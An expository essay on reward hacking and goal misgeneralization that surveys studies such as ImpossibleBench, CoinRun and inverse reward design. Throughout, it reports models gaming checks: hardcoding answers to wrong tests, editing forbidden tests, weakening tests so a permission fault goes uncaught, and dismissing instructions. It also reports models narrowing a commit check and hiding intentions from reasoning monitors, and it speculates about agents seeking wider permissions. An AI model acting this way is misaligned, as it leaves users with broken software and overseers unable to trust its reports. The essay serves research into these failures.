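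Khalifa and colleagues filtered the warm-up data with the flawed check itself, so the successful hacks stayed in. Removing those hacks too might have prevented the later hacking. The 2025 experiment doesn't rule this out, because o4-mini wasn't told to cheat, and its honest solutions probably contained much less reasoning about how to get past the check.

During on-policy training, a model can also learn to add a hack to a correct solution. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the function used to test its answer. The model found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps, and eventually tried to overwrite the function in nearly every answer, even when its solution was correct. In some runs, it later shifted from correct solutions with the overwrite to answers that relied only on the overwritten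 test.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) has a separate category for correct solutions that also tamper with the test. A grader that checked only whether the solution worked would give them full marks and reinforce the tampering. In the Qwen3-4B runs, however, tampering let wrong solutions earn reward, so those runs don't show that it would spread under accurate grading. When the researchers used correct labels to penalize hacks or screen them out of training, hacking fell. Correct labels thus seem to protect a model better in ordinary reinforcement learning than they did in the 2025 experiment.

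Reward hacks may persist longer when models learn them through reinforcement learning than when they learn them by imitation. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports on models trained in four environments with deliberate flaws. Other models learned the exploits by imitating a model that had already learned them, but in several cases the exploits lasted longer in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning.

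If a model's understanding of an action shapes what it learns from being rewarded for it, developers might be able to make hacking less harmful by changing that understanding. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, then teaching it to hack through reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with wrong tests. The documents were meant to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated settings, but they did not. This counts against the idea that any change in a model's stated beliefs will affect what it learns, although the documents may never have influenced its thinking while it was hacking.

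Developers could instead grade the reasoning as well as the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) recommends penalizing bad methods in training, after finding that models on science benchmarks sometimes guess an answer and check it rather than derive it. The paper conjectures that rewarding correct final answers encourages this, since a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model guessed or derived it. Azarbal saw a similar case for penalizing suspicious intentions in a model's written reasoning, but noted that safety researchers consider this a forbidden technique. A model trained this way may learn to stop writing such intentions down while still acting on them.

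## What the task is when the instructions leave things out

An agent that values finishing its task still has to work out what the task is, and instructions rarely specify it completely. Suppose a function that sorts dates fails one of its tests, and the user types "make the failing test pass". The user probably expects the agent to fix the mistake in the function, but the request doesn't mention the function.

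### Five readings of one request

On the narrowest reading, the agent has to get the testing software to report a pass by any route. A literal reading is slightly stricter, because the test that is failing now must itself pass. The agent can't delete or rewrite that test, but it can do anything to the code. The agent might instead take the task to be fixing the bug that the test exposed, or keeping the user's software in working order. An agent that has practiced on thousands of graded exercises might take the request to mean whatever graders accepted in those exercises.

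Usually a single edit satisfies all five readings, but sometimes they call for different actions. The test may wrongly require 2 May to come before 1 May. The test may be right, but correcting the function may break an invoice page that relied on the old order and has no tests of its own. Or the quickest fix may be to edit another team's settings file, which the user would never allow but didn't think to forbid.

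| What the agent takes the task to be | The test is wrong | The fix breaks the invoice page | The quickest fix edits another team's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the test green | Edits the test or special-cases the function | Submits the fix | Edits the file |
| Satisfying the literal words | Special-cases the function | Submits the fix | Edits the file |
| Fixing the bug | Keeps the function correct and leaves the test failing | Submits the fix | Edits the file |
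| Keeping the user's software working | Keeps the function correct and reports the test | Repairs the invoice page too | Edits the file if the user's software still works |
| Doing what past graders accepted | Special-cases the function if that used to pass | Submits the fix unless past graders checked other pages | Edits the file unless past graders penalized that |

None of the five readings reliably protects the other team's file, because they all concern the result, and the ban limits how the agent may work. An agent will leave the file alone only if its idea of the task includes the user's unstated wishes, or if it cares about something besides the task.

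How a model interprets its task also changes the earlier comparison of rewards, in which a reward-seeker came out 8 points ahead by exploiting flawed tests. A task-completer that interprets every assignment as "make the tests pass" has no reason to avoid exploiting them too, and if it is as good at spotting the flaws, the gap disappears. Flawed tests therefore push models away from the interpretations developers would prefer, but not from task goals as such, because a model can adapt by changing what it counts as finished.

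### What a buggy test does to the "specified goal"

A wrong test would lead Carlsmith's training saint, which pursues the specified goal, to write incorrect code. If the test expects 2 May before 1 May, the reward process rewards a function that puts them in that order, even though nobody has tampered with the reward process. Neither a training saint nor a task-completer cares about the score, but the training saint would write a special case to pass the test, while a task-completer that wanted to fix the bug would leave the test failing and lose the reward.

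The task depends on where the reward process begins. If the test is part of the measuring equipment, the process is meant to measure correct sorting, and the test is a faulty instrument. If the test is part of the assignment, the process rewards passing it. Carlsmith doubts that any single specified goal would survive much scrutiny, since the goal depends on which parts of the process one holds fixed. Deciding what a task-completer should do about the wrong test requires something outside the reward process, such as the instructions or what their writer intended.

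An agent that does what past graders accepted resembles a different case in Carlsmith's report. A model trained in 2023 might want to do whatever the 2023 reward process would have rewarded, and still want this in 2024 after its developers have replaced that process. Carlsmith considers this goal less likely than one that follows the current process, because further training would correct the model wherever the two processes disagreed. That correction ends when training does, so an agent could keep meeting its last graders' standards in work that nobody grades.

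### Treating a stated objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for a machine to reason about what its instructions leave out. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, but the robot later comes across lava. Its objective doesn't penalize lava, so a robot that takes the objective literally may drive straight in.

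The proposed solution is to treat the stated objective as evidence about what Alice wants, given the terrain she had in mind. That terrain had no lava, so an objective that penalized lava would have produced the same driving there. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that lava is safe.

In the mathematics, an objective is a list of weights w, one for each type of terrain, and φ(ξ) counts how much of each type a path ξ crosses. Let w* be the weights Alice really wants, w̃ the weights Alice states, and M̃ the environment Alice has in mind. The model assumes that Alice is a good but fallible designer:

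P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

The expectation is over the paths the robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃, so Alice tends to state objectives that would lead to good driving there by Alice's true standards. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some candidate w is what Alice really wants:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M̃) · P(w)

where P(w) is how likely the candidate seemed before Alice stated anything.

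A small case is easy to work out if Alice picks from a short list of objectives, as in the follow-up paper *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). The map Alice has in mind has two routes to the target, one across three dirt cells and one across three grass cells. Alice can state either of two objectives. The first gives 1 point for the target, 0.1 for each dirt cell and −0.2 for each grass cell (values from the original experiments). The second swaps the values for dirt and grass. Alice states the first, which makes the dirt route worth 1.3 and the grass route 0.4.

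The robot starts with three equally likely candidates for what Alice wants. The first is the stated objective with lava worth 0, the second is the stated objective with −10 for each lava cell, and the third is an objective that favors grass and gives lava a value of 0. Suppose β = 5 and the robot always drives the best route under the objective it receives. If Alice prefers dirt, the probability that she states this objective is e^6.5 / (e^6.5 + e^2), or about 0.989, whatever she thinks of lava. If she prefers grass, it is 0.011. After Alice states the objective, the probabilities of the three candidates are 49.7, 49.7 and 0.6 percent. Her choice almost rules out a preference for grass but leaves the two attitudes to lava equally likely.

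Now the robot reaches a map where the short route crosses two dirt cells and one lava cell, and a detour crosses three grass cells. The literal objective scores the short route at 1.2 and the detour at 0.4, so a robot that follows it drives through the lava. A robot that averages over the three candidates scores the short route at about −3.8 and the detour at 0.4, so it takes the detour.

Averaging can still fail. If the robot also considers it equally likely that a lava cell is worth +10, the average for the short route rises to about 1.2 and the robot drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible candidate, which keeps it on the detour. In their simulations, this robot entered lava less often than a literal one, even without a lava detector. It did worse when a classifier had already labeled every patch of ground as dirt, grass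 or target. The same caution keeps the robot away from unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected robots would need to ask their designers questions.

A user who types "make the failing test pass" is in Alice's position. The user presumably assumes the test is correct, in which case fixing the bug is the natural way to make it pass. The request is therefore weak evidence about what the user would want if the test were wrong, and the agent has to rely on what it knows about users, most of whom want software that works. This reasoning helps only an agent that cares what the user meant, since an agent whose goal is a passing test has no reason to work out what the user would want.

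### ImpossibleBench

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tested what models do when written instructions and tests conflict. They took programming tasks that came with a description and tests, and changed the tests so that no correct solution could pass. In the one-off version, they changed a single expected value. For example, a function that counts certain integers between 10 and 20 should have returned 2, but the altered test expected 3. In the conflicting version, they duplicated a check but gave the copy a different expected result, so that the tests contradicted each other.

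The researchers told the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests conflicted with the description. A model could pass only by violating these instructions, so they used the pass rate as a cheating rate. They built 103 pairs of impossible tasks from the hard puzzles in LiveCodeBench and 349 pairs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. A language model wrote the changes to the tests. For the software bugs, the researchers confirmed that the changed tests rejected both the original fix and the unrepaired program. Models could try up to 10 times and saw which tests had failed.

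GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off software tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent of the conflicting software tasks, and o3 passed 49 percent. Pass rates on the puzzles were much lower, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off puzzles.

Newer models still do this. On the conflicting software tasks, *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 28 to 30 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and 18 percent for Claude Fable 5. On the puzzles, with both versions combined, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports 21.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8 percent for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 percent for Haiku 5.5. The models in both studies had different tools and limits from those used in 2025, so the fall in rates is only a rough sign of improvement.

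*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of the benchmark's 348 one-off software tasks and 66 of its 348 conflicting ones because the changes had broken the test files, some of which no longer compiled. An agent that edits a broken test file may be doing ordinary maintenance.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that stronger models generally cheat more. In Ghosh's figures, however, Sonnet 5.5 cheated more than both the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also saw no clear trend with capability in its own evaluation, and attributed the differences between models largely to how developers had trained them.

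The way a model passes is some evidence of how it reads the task. When Claude models passed conflicting software tasks in 2025, they mostly edited the tests, which the instructions had forbidden. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In one task, the tests required the same value to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 wrote a class of objects that counted as equal to any string. This obeyed the ban on editing tests but defeated the purpose of the code. An agent following the literal instructions might do this, but so might a reward-seeker, so the method alone doesn't identify the goal.

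The wording of the instructions affected how often the models passed the conflicting tests. The loosest version asked the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, and GPT-5 passed 92 percent of the conflicting puzzles. That is weak evidence of disobedience, because the user had asked for passing tests. But GPT-5 and o3 both still passed more than 85 percent when the instructions didn't mention passing tests, so they evidently treated passing as part of the task. The strictest version, which told them to stop and not to tailor the code to the tests, lowered the rate to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3. On the conflicting software tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

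One of Ghosh's comparisons is a reason to be cautious about concluding that GPT-5 had misunderstood the puzzles until the instructions became clear. Telling Sonnet 5.5 not to special-case tests cut its cheating from 22 of 60 one-off puzzles to 1. But the sentence "This session is recorded" cut it to 6, although it adds nothing about what the user wants.

*Why do models task game*, a study of models' motives for faking success, held the instructions fixed and varied the scoring. The researchers asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, and one of the six tests wrongly said that 7 is not prime. The model could read the script that computed its reward, and it usually recognized that the wrong test was a mistake. It hardcoded the wrong answer more often when the script gave credit only for passing all six tests than when it gave credit for each test. This was true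 even when the rules forbade hardcoding.

The assignment was the same in both versions, so a misreading of it doesn't explain the difference. The model responded to whether there was any partial credit, but not to how much. An agent that weighed rewards carefully should have responded to the amount. The result fits somewhat better with an agent that aims to avoid complete failure, although a crude form of reward-seeking could produce the same behavior.

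### Whether agents ask

An agent that is unsure what the user means can ask. Suppose it gives probability p to the likelier of two readings, and that finishing the right task is worth 1 and finishing the wrong one 0. Guessing is then worth p. If asking costs c in delay and annoyance, it is worth 1 − c, so the agent should ask when c < 1 − p. At 90 percent confidence, it should ask only if the interruption costs less than a tenth of the value of the task. If a wrong guess also does damage d, the condition becomes

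c < (1 − p)(1 + d)

With d = 10 and the same confidence, the right side is 1.1, so asking is worthwhile even if the loss from asking equals the value of the whole task.

Training may teach an agent not to ask about what the instructions leave out, even if the tests are accurate. If nobody is there to answer during an episode, an agent that stops to ask gets no reward, while one that guesses sometimes passes.

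Zhong and colleagues let models end an attempt by flagging the task for a human, which greatly reduced cheating in some of them. On the conflicting software tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The earlier instructions had also told the models to stop, but the test loop kept returning failures and prompting another attempt. Some of the cheating therefore came from models that would have handed the problem back if they could.

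Liang and colleagues tested more directly whether models ask before acting, using 100 coding scenarios and 100 everyday ones. In each, a user requests an action but leaves out something important, and the model can find a reason to check first by looking at the files or records. In one coding scenario, the user wants to fix unreliable logins with a change suggested by the operations team. The settings show that this change would let people in without verification whenever the identity service is slow. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 went ahead without asking in fewer than 1 percent of runs, while GPT-5.6 did so in 15 to 18 percent.

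The agents' habit of asking before acting was easy to undo. In separate sessions, the user told them to stop asking for confirmation during minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the agents saved a note about this. With such a note in memory, Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without asking in 81 percent of the coding scenarios and Opus 4.7 in 49 percent. The researchers had a model rate 599 notes, and it rated 93 percent of them as broader than what the user had said. Inverse reward design would do the opposite and interpret the user's remark in light of the chore that prompted it.

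The stakes in these scenarios were high, with a median rating of 9 out of 10, and the agent could find the reason for asking. A faulty test in a routine repair looks less serious. That may partly explain why Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 almost always checked with the user in these scenarios but still passed more than a quarter of the impossible software tasks.

Agents can also settle an ambiguity in whichever way makes the task easiest to finish. *Why do models task game* describes a task in which DeepSeek v4 Pro had to write a check that would run on all the Python files in a folder and block any commit with type errors, then get its own commit through that check. The folder already contained 258 type errors. In 69 of 100 runs the model didn't fix them, and it usually wrote a check that covered only the files in the current commit. In its reasoning, it often treated this as a possible meaning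 of "all Python files". But these models were not simply following the literal words. The same study found DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code keeping changes that missed a speed target, even though the user had told them to revert such changes.

### Changed beliefs and changed goals

Suppose an honest agent trains on tasks with wrong tests and learns to special-case them. The obvious interpretation is that the agent now wants to pass tests. In its discussion of behavioral selection, Redwood Research raises the possibility that training instead left the agent's goal unchanged and changed its belief about what the developers want. The agent would still be trying to do what they asked, but would now think they were asking for hardcoded answers.

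An agent that hardcodes answers because it mistakenly believes developers want them behaves the same during training as an agent that hardcodes because it wants the tests to pass. Redwood Research suggests that the two would differ if developers convinced them that hardcoded answers are unwanted. The first agent would stop hardcoding, while the second would continue.

It may be hard to convince the agent that the developers don't want it to pass wrong tests. Let q be the agent's probability that they do, and suppose that it special-cases whenever q is above one half. Training has raised q to 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1. The developers then say that they don't want hardcoded answers, and the agent judges that they would be 100 times as likely to say this if it were true than if it were false. The odds fall to 0.19 to 1, which puts q at about 16 percent, and the agent stops special-casing.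 But if training has raised q to 99.99 percent, the same statement only lowers it to about 99 percent, and the agent carries on. An observer who sees only this behavior can't tell the entrenched belief from a changed goal. Training can also make the statement weaker evidence. If the prompts in training forbade special-casing while the tests kept rewarding it, the agent may learn that nobody means such bans.

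A change in behavior can be misleading too. A reward-seeker told that developers dislike hardcoding may stop because it expects stricter grading. A better experiment would convince the agent that the developers want correct code but that the wrong test will still determine its score. An agent that had only misunderstood what the developers wanted should then write the correct function even though it fails the test, while one that wants a passing test or a high reward should special-case the test. The developers could also offer to answer a question without penalty. If the test looks wrong, an agent that wants to do what they intend has a reason to ask, while one that only wants the test to pass does not.

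The prime-number task comes close to this experiment. DeepSeek v4 Pro hardcoded in some runs even though it had rules against hardcoding and could see that the script would reward it for passing anyway. That is evidence against a simple misunderstanding, although a model that had learned to ignore such rules might do the same. GPT-5's fall from 92 to 1 percent on the conflicting puzzles looks more like the result of a mistaken belief that clear instructions could correct. Individual cases can be hard to classify even with the model's explanation. In one impossible task, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to stop a database tool from relying on outdated option names, but a test still expected the old name to take priority. Opus wrote code to satisfy the test and explained that this preserved backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had made up an excuse or misunderstood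 the requirements.

*The Memory Trap* shows how much a model's behavior can change without further training. Liang and colleagues gave agents ten maintenance jobs in which the code was right and the test was out of date, so the proper repair was to update the test. The agents kept notes as they worked. With these notes in memory, Opus 4.8's cheating rate on the conflicting software tasks rose from 29 to 74 percent, while Fable 5's went from 18 to 19 percent. Opus 4.8's weights had not changed, so training had not given it a new goal. In one run, Sonnet 5 dismissed the instruction not to modify tests as boilerplate.

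The notes may have worked more like standing orders than like beliefs. In a related experiment, the tests were right and the code had real faults, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. In 82 percent of runs with its notes in memory, Sonnet 5 changed the tests so that they no longer caught the fault. When it had full transcripts of the same maintenance sessions instead, it did so in 1 percent of runs. If it had formed a belief from those sessions, it should have been able to form the same belief from the transcripts. The transcripts also recorded why each old test was out of date, a reason missing from a note that only gives the instruction to update failing tests.

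If training on wrong tests mainly changes what a model believes users want, developers can limit the damage by stating their wishes explicitly during training. Inoculation prompting does this by telling the model that it may exploit the test in a given exercise, which gives it less reason to revise that belief for other tasks. If training has instead made passing tests a terminal goal, clearer instructions later will help only when the model has some other reason to follow them.

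## A coin at the end of the level and how task goals carry over to new tasks

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the grading is accurate and the task is clear. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left edge of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version of the game in which the coin was always in the same place.

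### The CoinRun experiment

The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels generated by software. In every level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and touching the coin ended the episode. An agent that aimed to run right would therefore have behaved the same way, and earned the same reward, as one that aimed to get the coin.

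After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places in new levels. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels. A policy that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50 percent, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's small lead may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping at the end wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

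Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for a different goal. To separate it from a plain loss of ability, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One number, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that path averaged over policies that each pursue some goal. The other, p_dev(τ), is its probability averaged over policies that only react to what is in front of them. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and, on average,

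p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The researchers tried this method on artificial paths in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed policy had produced the paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and a probability of 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point.

The CoinRun agent might have learned to run right or to run to the wall. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The training method also uses a critic, a second output of the network that predicts how much reward is coming. The critic's predictions were highest at the wall, with no discernible difference between walls with a coin and walls without one. A single training run had thus produced two different substitutes for the coin, running right for the agent and the wall for the critic.

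The 100,000 training levels varied in many ways, but the coin was always at the end. When the researchers placed it at random in 2 percent of the levels, the agents became much better at seeking it, and larger shares helped more. At 2 percent, seeking the coin would have earned only slightly more reward than ignoring it. If an agent that ignored the coin still ran into it about 55 percent of the time when it was placed at random, as the rightward policy did, it would miss the coin in only about 0.9 percent of all training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

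Variety in training did not always work so quickly. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a larger and larger region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though this no longer reliably led it to the cheese.

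Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity without giving the agent any new rewards. Their software used images from 50 levels with moved coins to produce two candidates for what had earned the reward, reaching the coin and reaching the right end of the level. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42 percent of levels. When a person chose the correct candidate from a pair of sample images and the agent trained on that choice, the rate rose to 71.70 percent.

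### Coins, cupcakes and keys

Carlsmith imagines a similar mistake about what kind of thing to collect. Developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only gold objects in its training environment. The model comes to want gold things in general, which earns just as much reward in training. If it later reaches a place where gold cupcakes are easier to get than gold coins, it collects the cupcakes and its reward falls. This model isn't a schemer, because it never aimed at high reward.

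Langosco and colleagues found a similar real case. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow color more than shape. The agent could not have learned from the reward which feature mattered, because the training target had both.

An agent can also learn to pursue a means to the rewarded goal instead of the goal itself. In another maze, the agent earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent often collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of the keys it was already carrying.

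*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a weaker form of this attraction in a language-model agent. The agent always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal. It did slightly worse when there was a key but no door, though the task was simpler. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A coding agent could similarly come to value passing tests, which are normally a step toward working software, even where passing them achieves nothing.

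### One general goal or a bundle

A model that trains on many kinds of task could end up with a task goal in either of two forms. It could have a bundle of goals, one for each type of task, so that it wants bugs fixed when it sees faulty code and proofs found when it sees a conjecture. Or it could have one general goal that points to whatever task someone has assigned. Let wₖ be the share of training tasks that belong to type k. If the grading is accurate, both models have an expected reward of

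E[R] = Σₖ wₖ · P(C = 1 | type k)

where C is again 1 if the model completes the task. Two equally able models complete the same share of each type, so they earn the same total. A type that never comes up in training has a weight of zero, and nothing a model would do with such a task can affect its reward.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two goals lead to the same behavior in the training environments but different behavior elsewhere. The paper adds that results about predicting an agent's choices in new settings often assume a fixed and known goal, an assumption that doesn't hold here.

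The idea of a goal that points to something else is also disputed. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, distinguishes models that represent the intended goal directly from models that reach it through a pointer to something in their picture of the world. In his example, Jesus Christ is aligned with God because he directly values what God values, while Martin Luther is aligned because he values doing whatever the Bible says.

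Carlsmith doubts that the distinction is real. A model's picture of the world can include gold coins, so a goal of getting gold coins could also point to something in that picture. Likewise, a person who values pleasure values whatever their concept of pleasure refers to. Hubinger replied that goals will essentially always be closer to pointers, and that the classification includes the direct kind mainly for teaching, because many people assume it is the default. Carlsmith answered that this still doesn't explain what a direct representation would be.

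For task goals, Carlsmith's doubt seems right, because "bugs fixed" depends on a concept of bugs as much as "whatever the user assigned" depends on a concept of assignments. The useful difference is in how an agent behaves when the assignment changes and everything else stays the same, since only a general goal's target changes with the assignment. Suppose a user gives the agent a faulty date function and asks for a list of the bugs, with no repairs. An agent with the general goal writes the list, while an agent whose goal is to fix bugs has a reason to repair the function anyway.

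Developers could add such assignments to training, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a few levels. If 2 in every 100 tasks were to list bugs without repairing them, and agents succeed at 70 percent of tasks, the bug-fixing agent would lose 1.4 percentage points of its 70 percent success rate. That relative loss is about twice the one that accompanied the change in CoinRun. But a language model could also recover those points by adding "bugs listed" to its bundle for requests for a list, and still have no general goal of doing what the user assigned.

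### Four unfamiliar kinds of work

Suppose two agents, one with a bundle and one with the general goal, have trained on fixing bugs and finding proofs. A user now asks them to speed up a slow program and supplies tests that check only whether its output stays the same. Because the tests look familiar, the first agent may apply the part of its bundle that deals with code. If that part has become "get the tests to pass", the agent has nothing to do, since the tests already pass. The agent with the general goal starts looking for ways to make the program faster.

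If the tests also enforced a time limit, both agents would do the same work. Much new coding work is probably like this, because a familiar kind of check covers most of what the user wants. Good results on such work are evidence that a model's skills carry over, but little evidence of which form its goal takes.

A request to keep a server running has no natural end, whereas every training task ended in success or failure. An agent that wants outages repaired acts when the server goes down and has no goal to pursue in between. With the general goal, much depends on what the agent takes the assignment to be. It might consider the task finished once the server is up, or it might take the task to last until someone calls it off. In the second case, the length of the assignment determines how far ahead the agent has reason to plan. If the server has a chance h of failing on any given day, the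 chance that it runs without failure for T days is

(1 − h)^T

Cutting h from 0.1 to 0.01 percent raises the chance of a faultless day from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, which is hardly worth the effort. The same cut raises the chance of a faultless year from 69 to 96 percent. A long assignment can therefore give an agent strong reasons to seek spare machines or wider permissions, while a one-day assignment would not. A reward-seeker has those reasons only if these precautions affect its reward on the current episode.

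For some tasks, nobody can check whether the agent has succeeded. For example, a user might ask it to confirm that a large program has no security holes, but no ordinary test can show that it has found them all. Accurate grading requires tasks that someone or something can check, so in training "finished" and "confirmed as finished" always went together, like the coin and the right end of the level. An agent with the general goal could have learned either meaning. If its goal is to finish the task, a clean report isn't enough while holes remain, but if its goal is confirmation, a report that looks thorough might be. The bundle is also compatible with both, because "bugs found" would keep the agent searching and "scan passed" would let it stop. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives a similar example, in which an agent learns to predict whether code is correct and then meets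 adversarial code, on which goals that agreed in training lead to different behavior.

A conversation may also set no task, as when someone describes a bad week and asks for nothing. A goal of completing the assigned task then doesn't apply, and the reply has to come from other habits, such as those the model learned from human text or from training on ordinary chat. But a model may also respond as if there were a task. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a short list of remarks, such as what to do if it is sunny and what to do if it is raining, and the model answered with a program. Gemini 3 analyzed code containing the user's highly personal comments and called them distracting and unsettling. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes treated a message about a child locked in a room as a riddle.

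Murray and colleagues attribute such replies to how developers assemble training data from separate sets, each meant to teach one behavior. The model also learns incidental features of each set, such as its formatting or vocabulary, and uses them as cues for when to apply the behavior. The researchers traced several failures in Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is all public, to such patterns in the supervised examples, and the patterns survived later reinforcement learning. When the researchers reworded the prompts that had caused failures in various models, the average failure rate fell only slightly and mostly stayed in the tens of percent.

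A bundle whose parts respond to surface cues would probably fail in these ways. But a model with a general goal would also write the program if it mistook a remark about the weather for a request for code, so the failures don't rule out such a goal. The researchers found the prompts through an automated search for failures, so the examples are weak evidence of how often such replies occur in ordinary use.

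### Why training might favor one broad goal

Redwood Research argues that a goal which applies everywhere gets reinforced more often. Suppose an agent has trained on ten types of task and succeeded 100 times on each. If it has both a general goal of completing tasks and a narrow goal for each type, training has strengthened the general goal 1,000 times and each narrow goal 100 times. On the first task of an eleventh type, none of the narrow goals applies, but the general goal already has a strong influence. It is likely to lead to the first successes, which strengthen it further.

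Language models learn text in a similar way. Training on a passage strengthens both the memory of that passage and general rules that would have helped predict it. The general rules also help predict other passages, so training reinforces them more overall.

In its discussion of behavioral selection, the group also raised a problem with its own argument. Developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, such as one fixed reward model and a set of test cases. A model could then earn full reward on every task with one motive for each kind. The eleventh type of task would have a new subject but a familiar kind of grading, so an existing motive would cover it. This kludge may also work faster, because following a habit tied to a context takes less reasoning than working out what a general goal requires. But an agent with a general goal could develop the same habits and fall back on the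 goal only when they fail.

The argument for a broad goal is therefore stronger the more the grading varies and the more subjects the tasks cover. If a model trains on a thousand coding exercises with unit tests, each one can strengthen the goal "get the tests to pass". These exercises resemble the CoinRun levels, in which the obstacles varied but the coin was always at the end.

A kludge that follows the graders would also differ from a bundle of task goals. It might contain "get the tests to pass" and "write what the reward model likes" instead of "bugs fixed" and "questions answered". Both earn the same reward when grading is accurate, but the kludge would leave the slow program as it is, while a bundle that included "programs made faster" would lead the model to speed it up. Redwood Research suspects that narrow learned behaviors, such as hardcoding the answers to faulty tests, are less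 dangerous than reward-seeking because they are less ambitious and less coherent outside the usual circumstances.

### What language models carry over

Most of the direct evidence from language models concerns cheating, which is easier to measure than a wish to finish the task. Khalifa and colleagues gave ordinary programming problems to the models that had trained on their arithmetic game, in which a model could tamper with the files that checked its answer. The models also cheated on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and, less often, on harder problems from the practice site LeetCode. The researchers attribute the lower rate on LeetCode to cheating being harder to do successfully there.

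Cheating spreads less readily from coding to other work. *It's Just a Small Weapon* describes how researchers trained the open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that it could exploit. Its hacking rate rose from 3 to 38 percent on ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench puzzles, but only slightly on written tasks that include a crude scoring rule, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it uses words like "grateful". However, the model had often exploited those rules before training, so there was less room for an increase.

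The same researchers tried to get good behavior to spread from conversation to code. They first taught models a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. Then, during the training on exploitable code, they spent about a quarter of each step rewarding the models for following the rules in conversation, including in questions about gaming a metric. This did not reduce hacking on the coding tasks. The models apparently learned to follow the no-gaming rule in conversation and break it in code. A bundle of goals would allow this, whereas a single goal of obeying the rules would have earned less reward in the coding environments, where breaking them was rewarded.

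In another experiment, researchers trained the open models GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on many coding environments that could be exploited in different ways. The models went on to hack in environments they had never seen, but very unevenly. In a maze task, they could have found the file that computed their reward and seen how to game it. They rarely looked, but exploited the file when they did. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a set of exploits and a slight inclination to use them, since a general drive for reward should have produced more even gains. Poor exploration could also explain the uneven results. A model that wants reward but doesn't think to inspect the file would fail too, just as an agent can want the coin but be unable to reach it.

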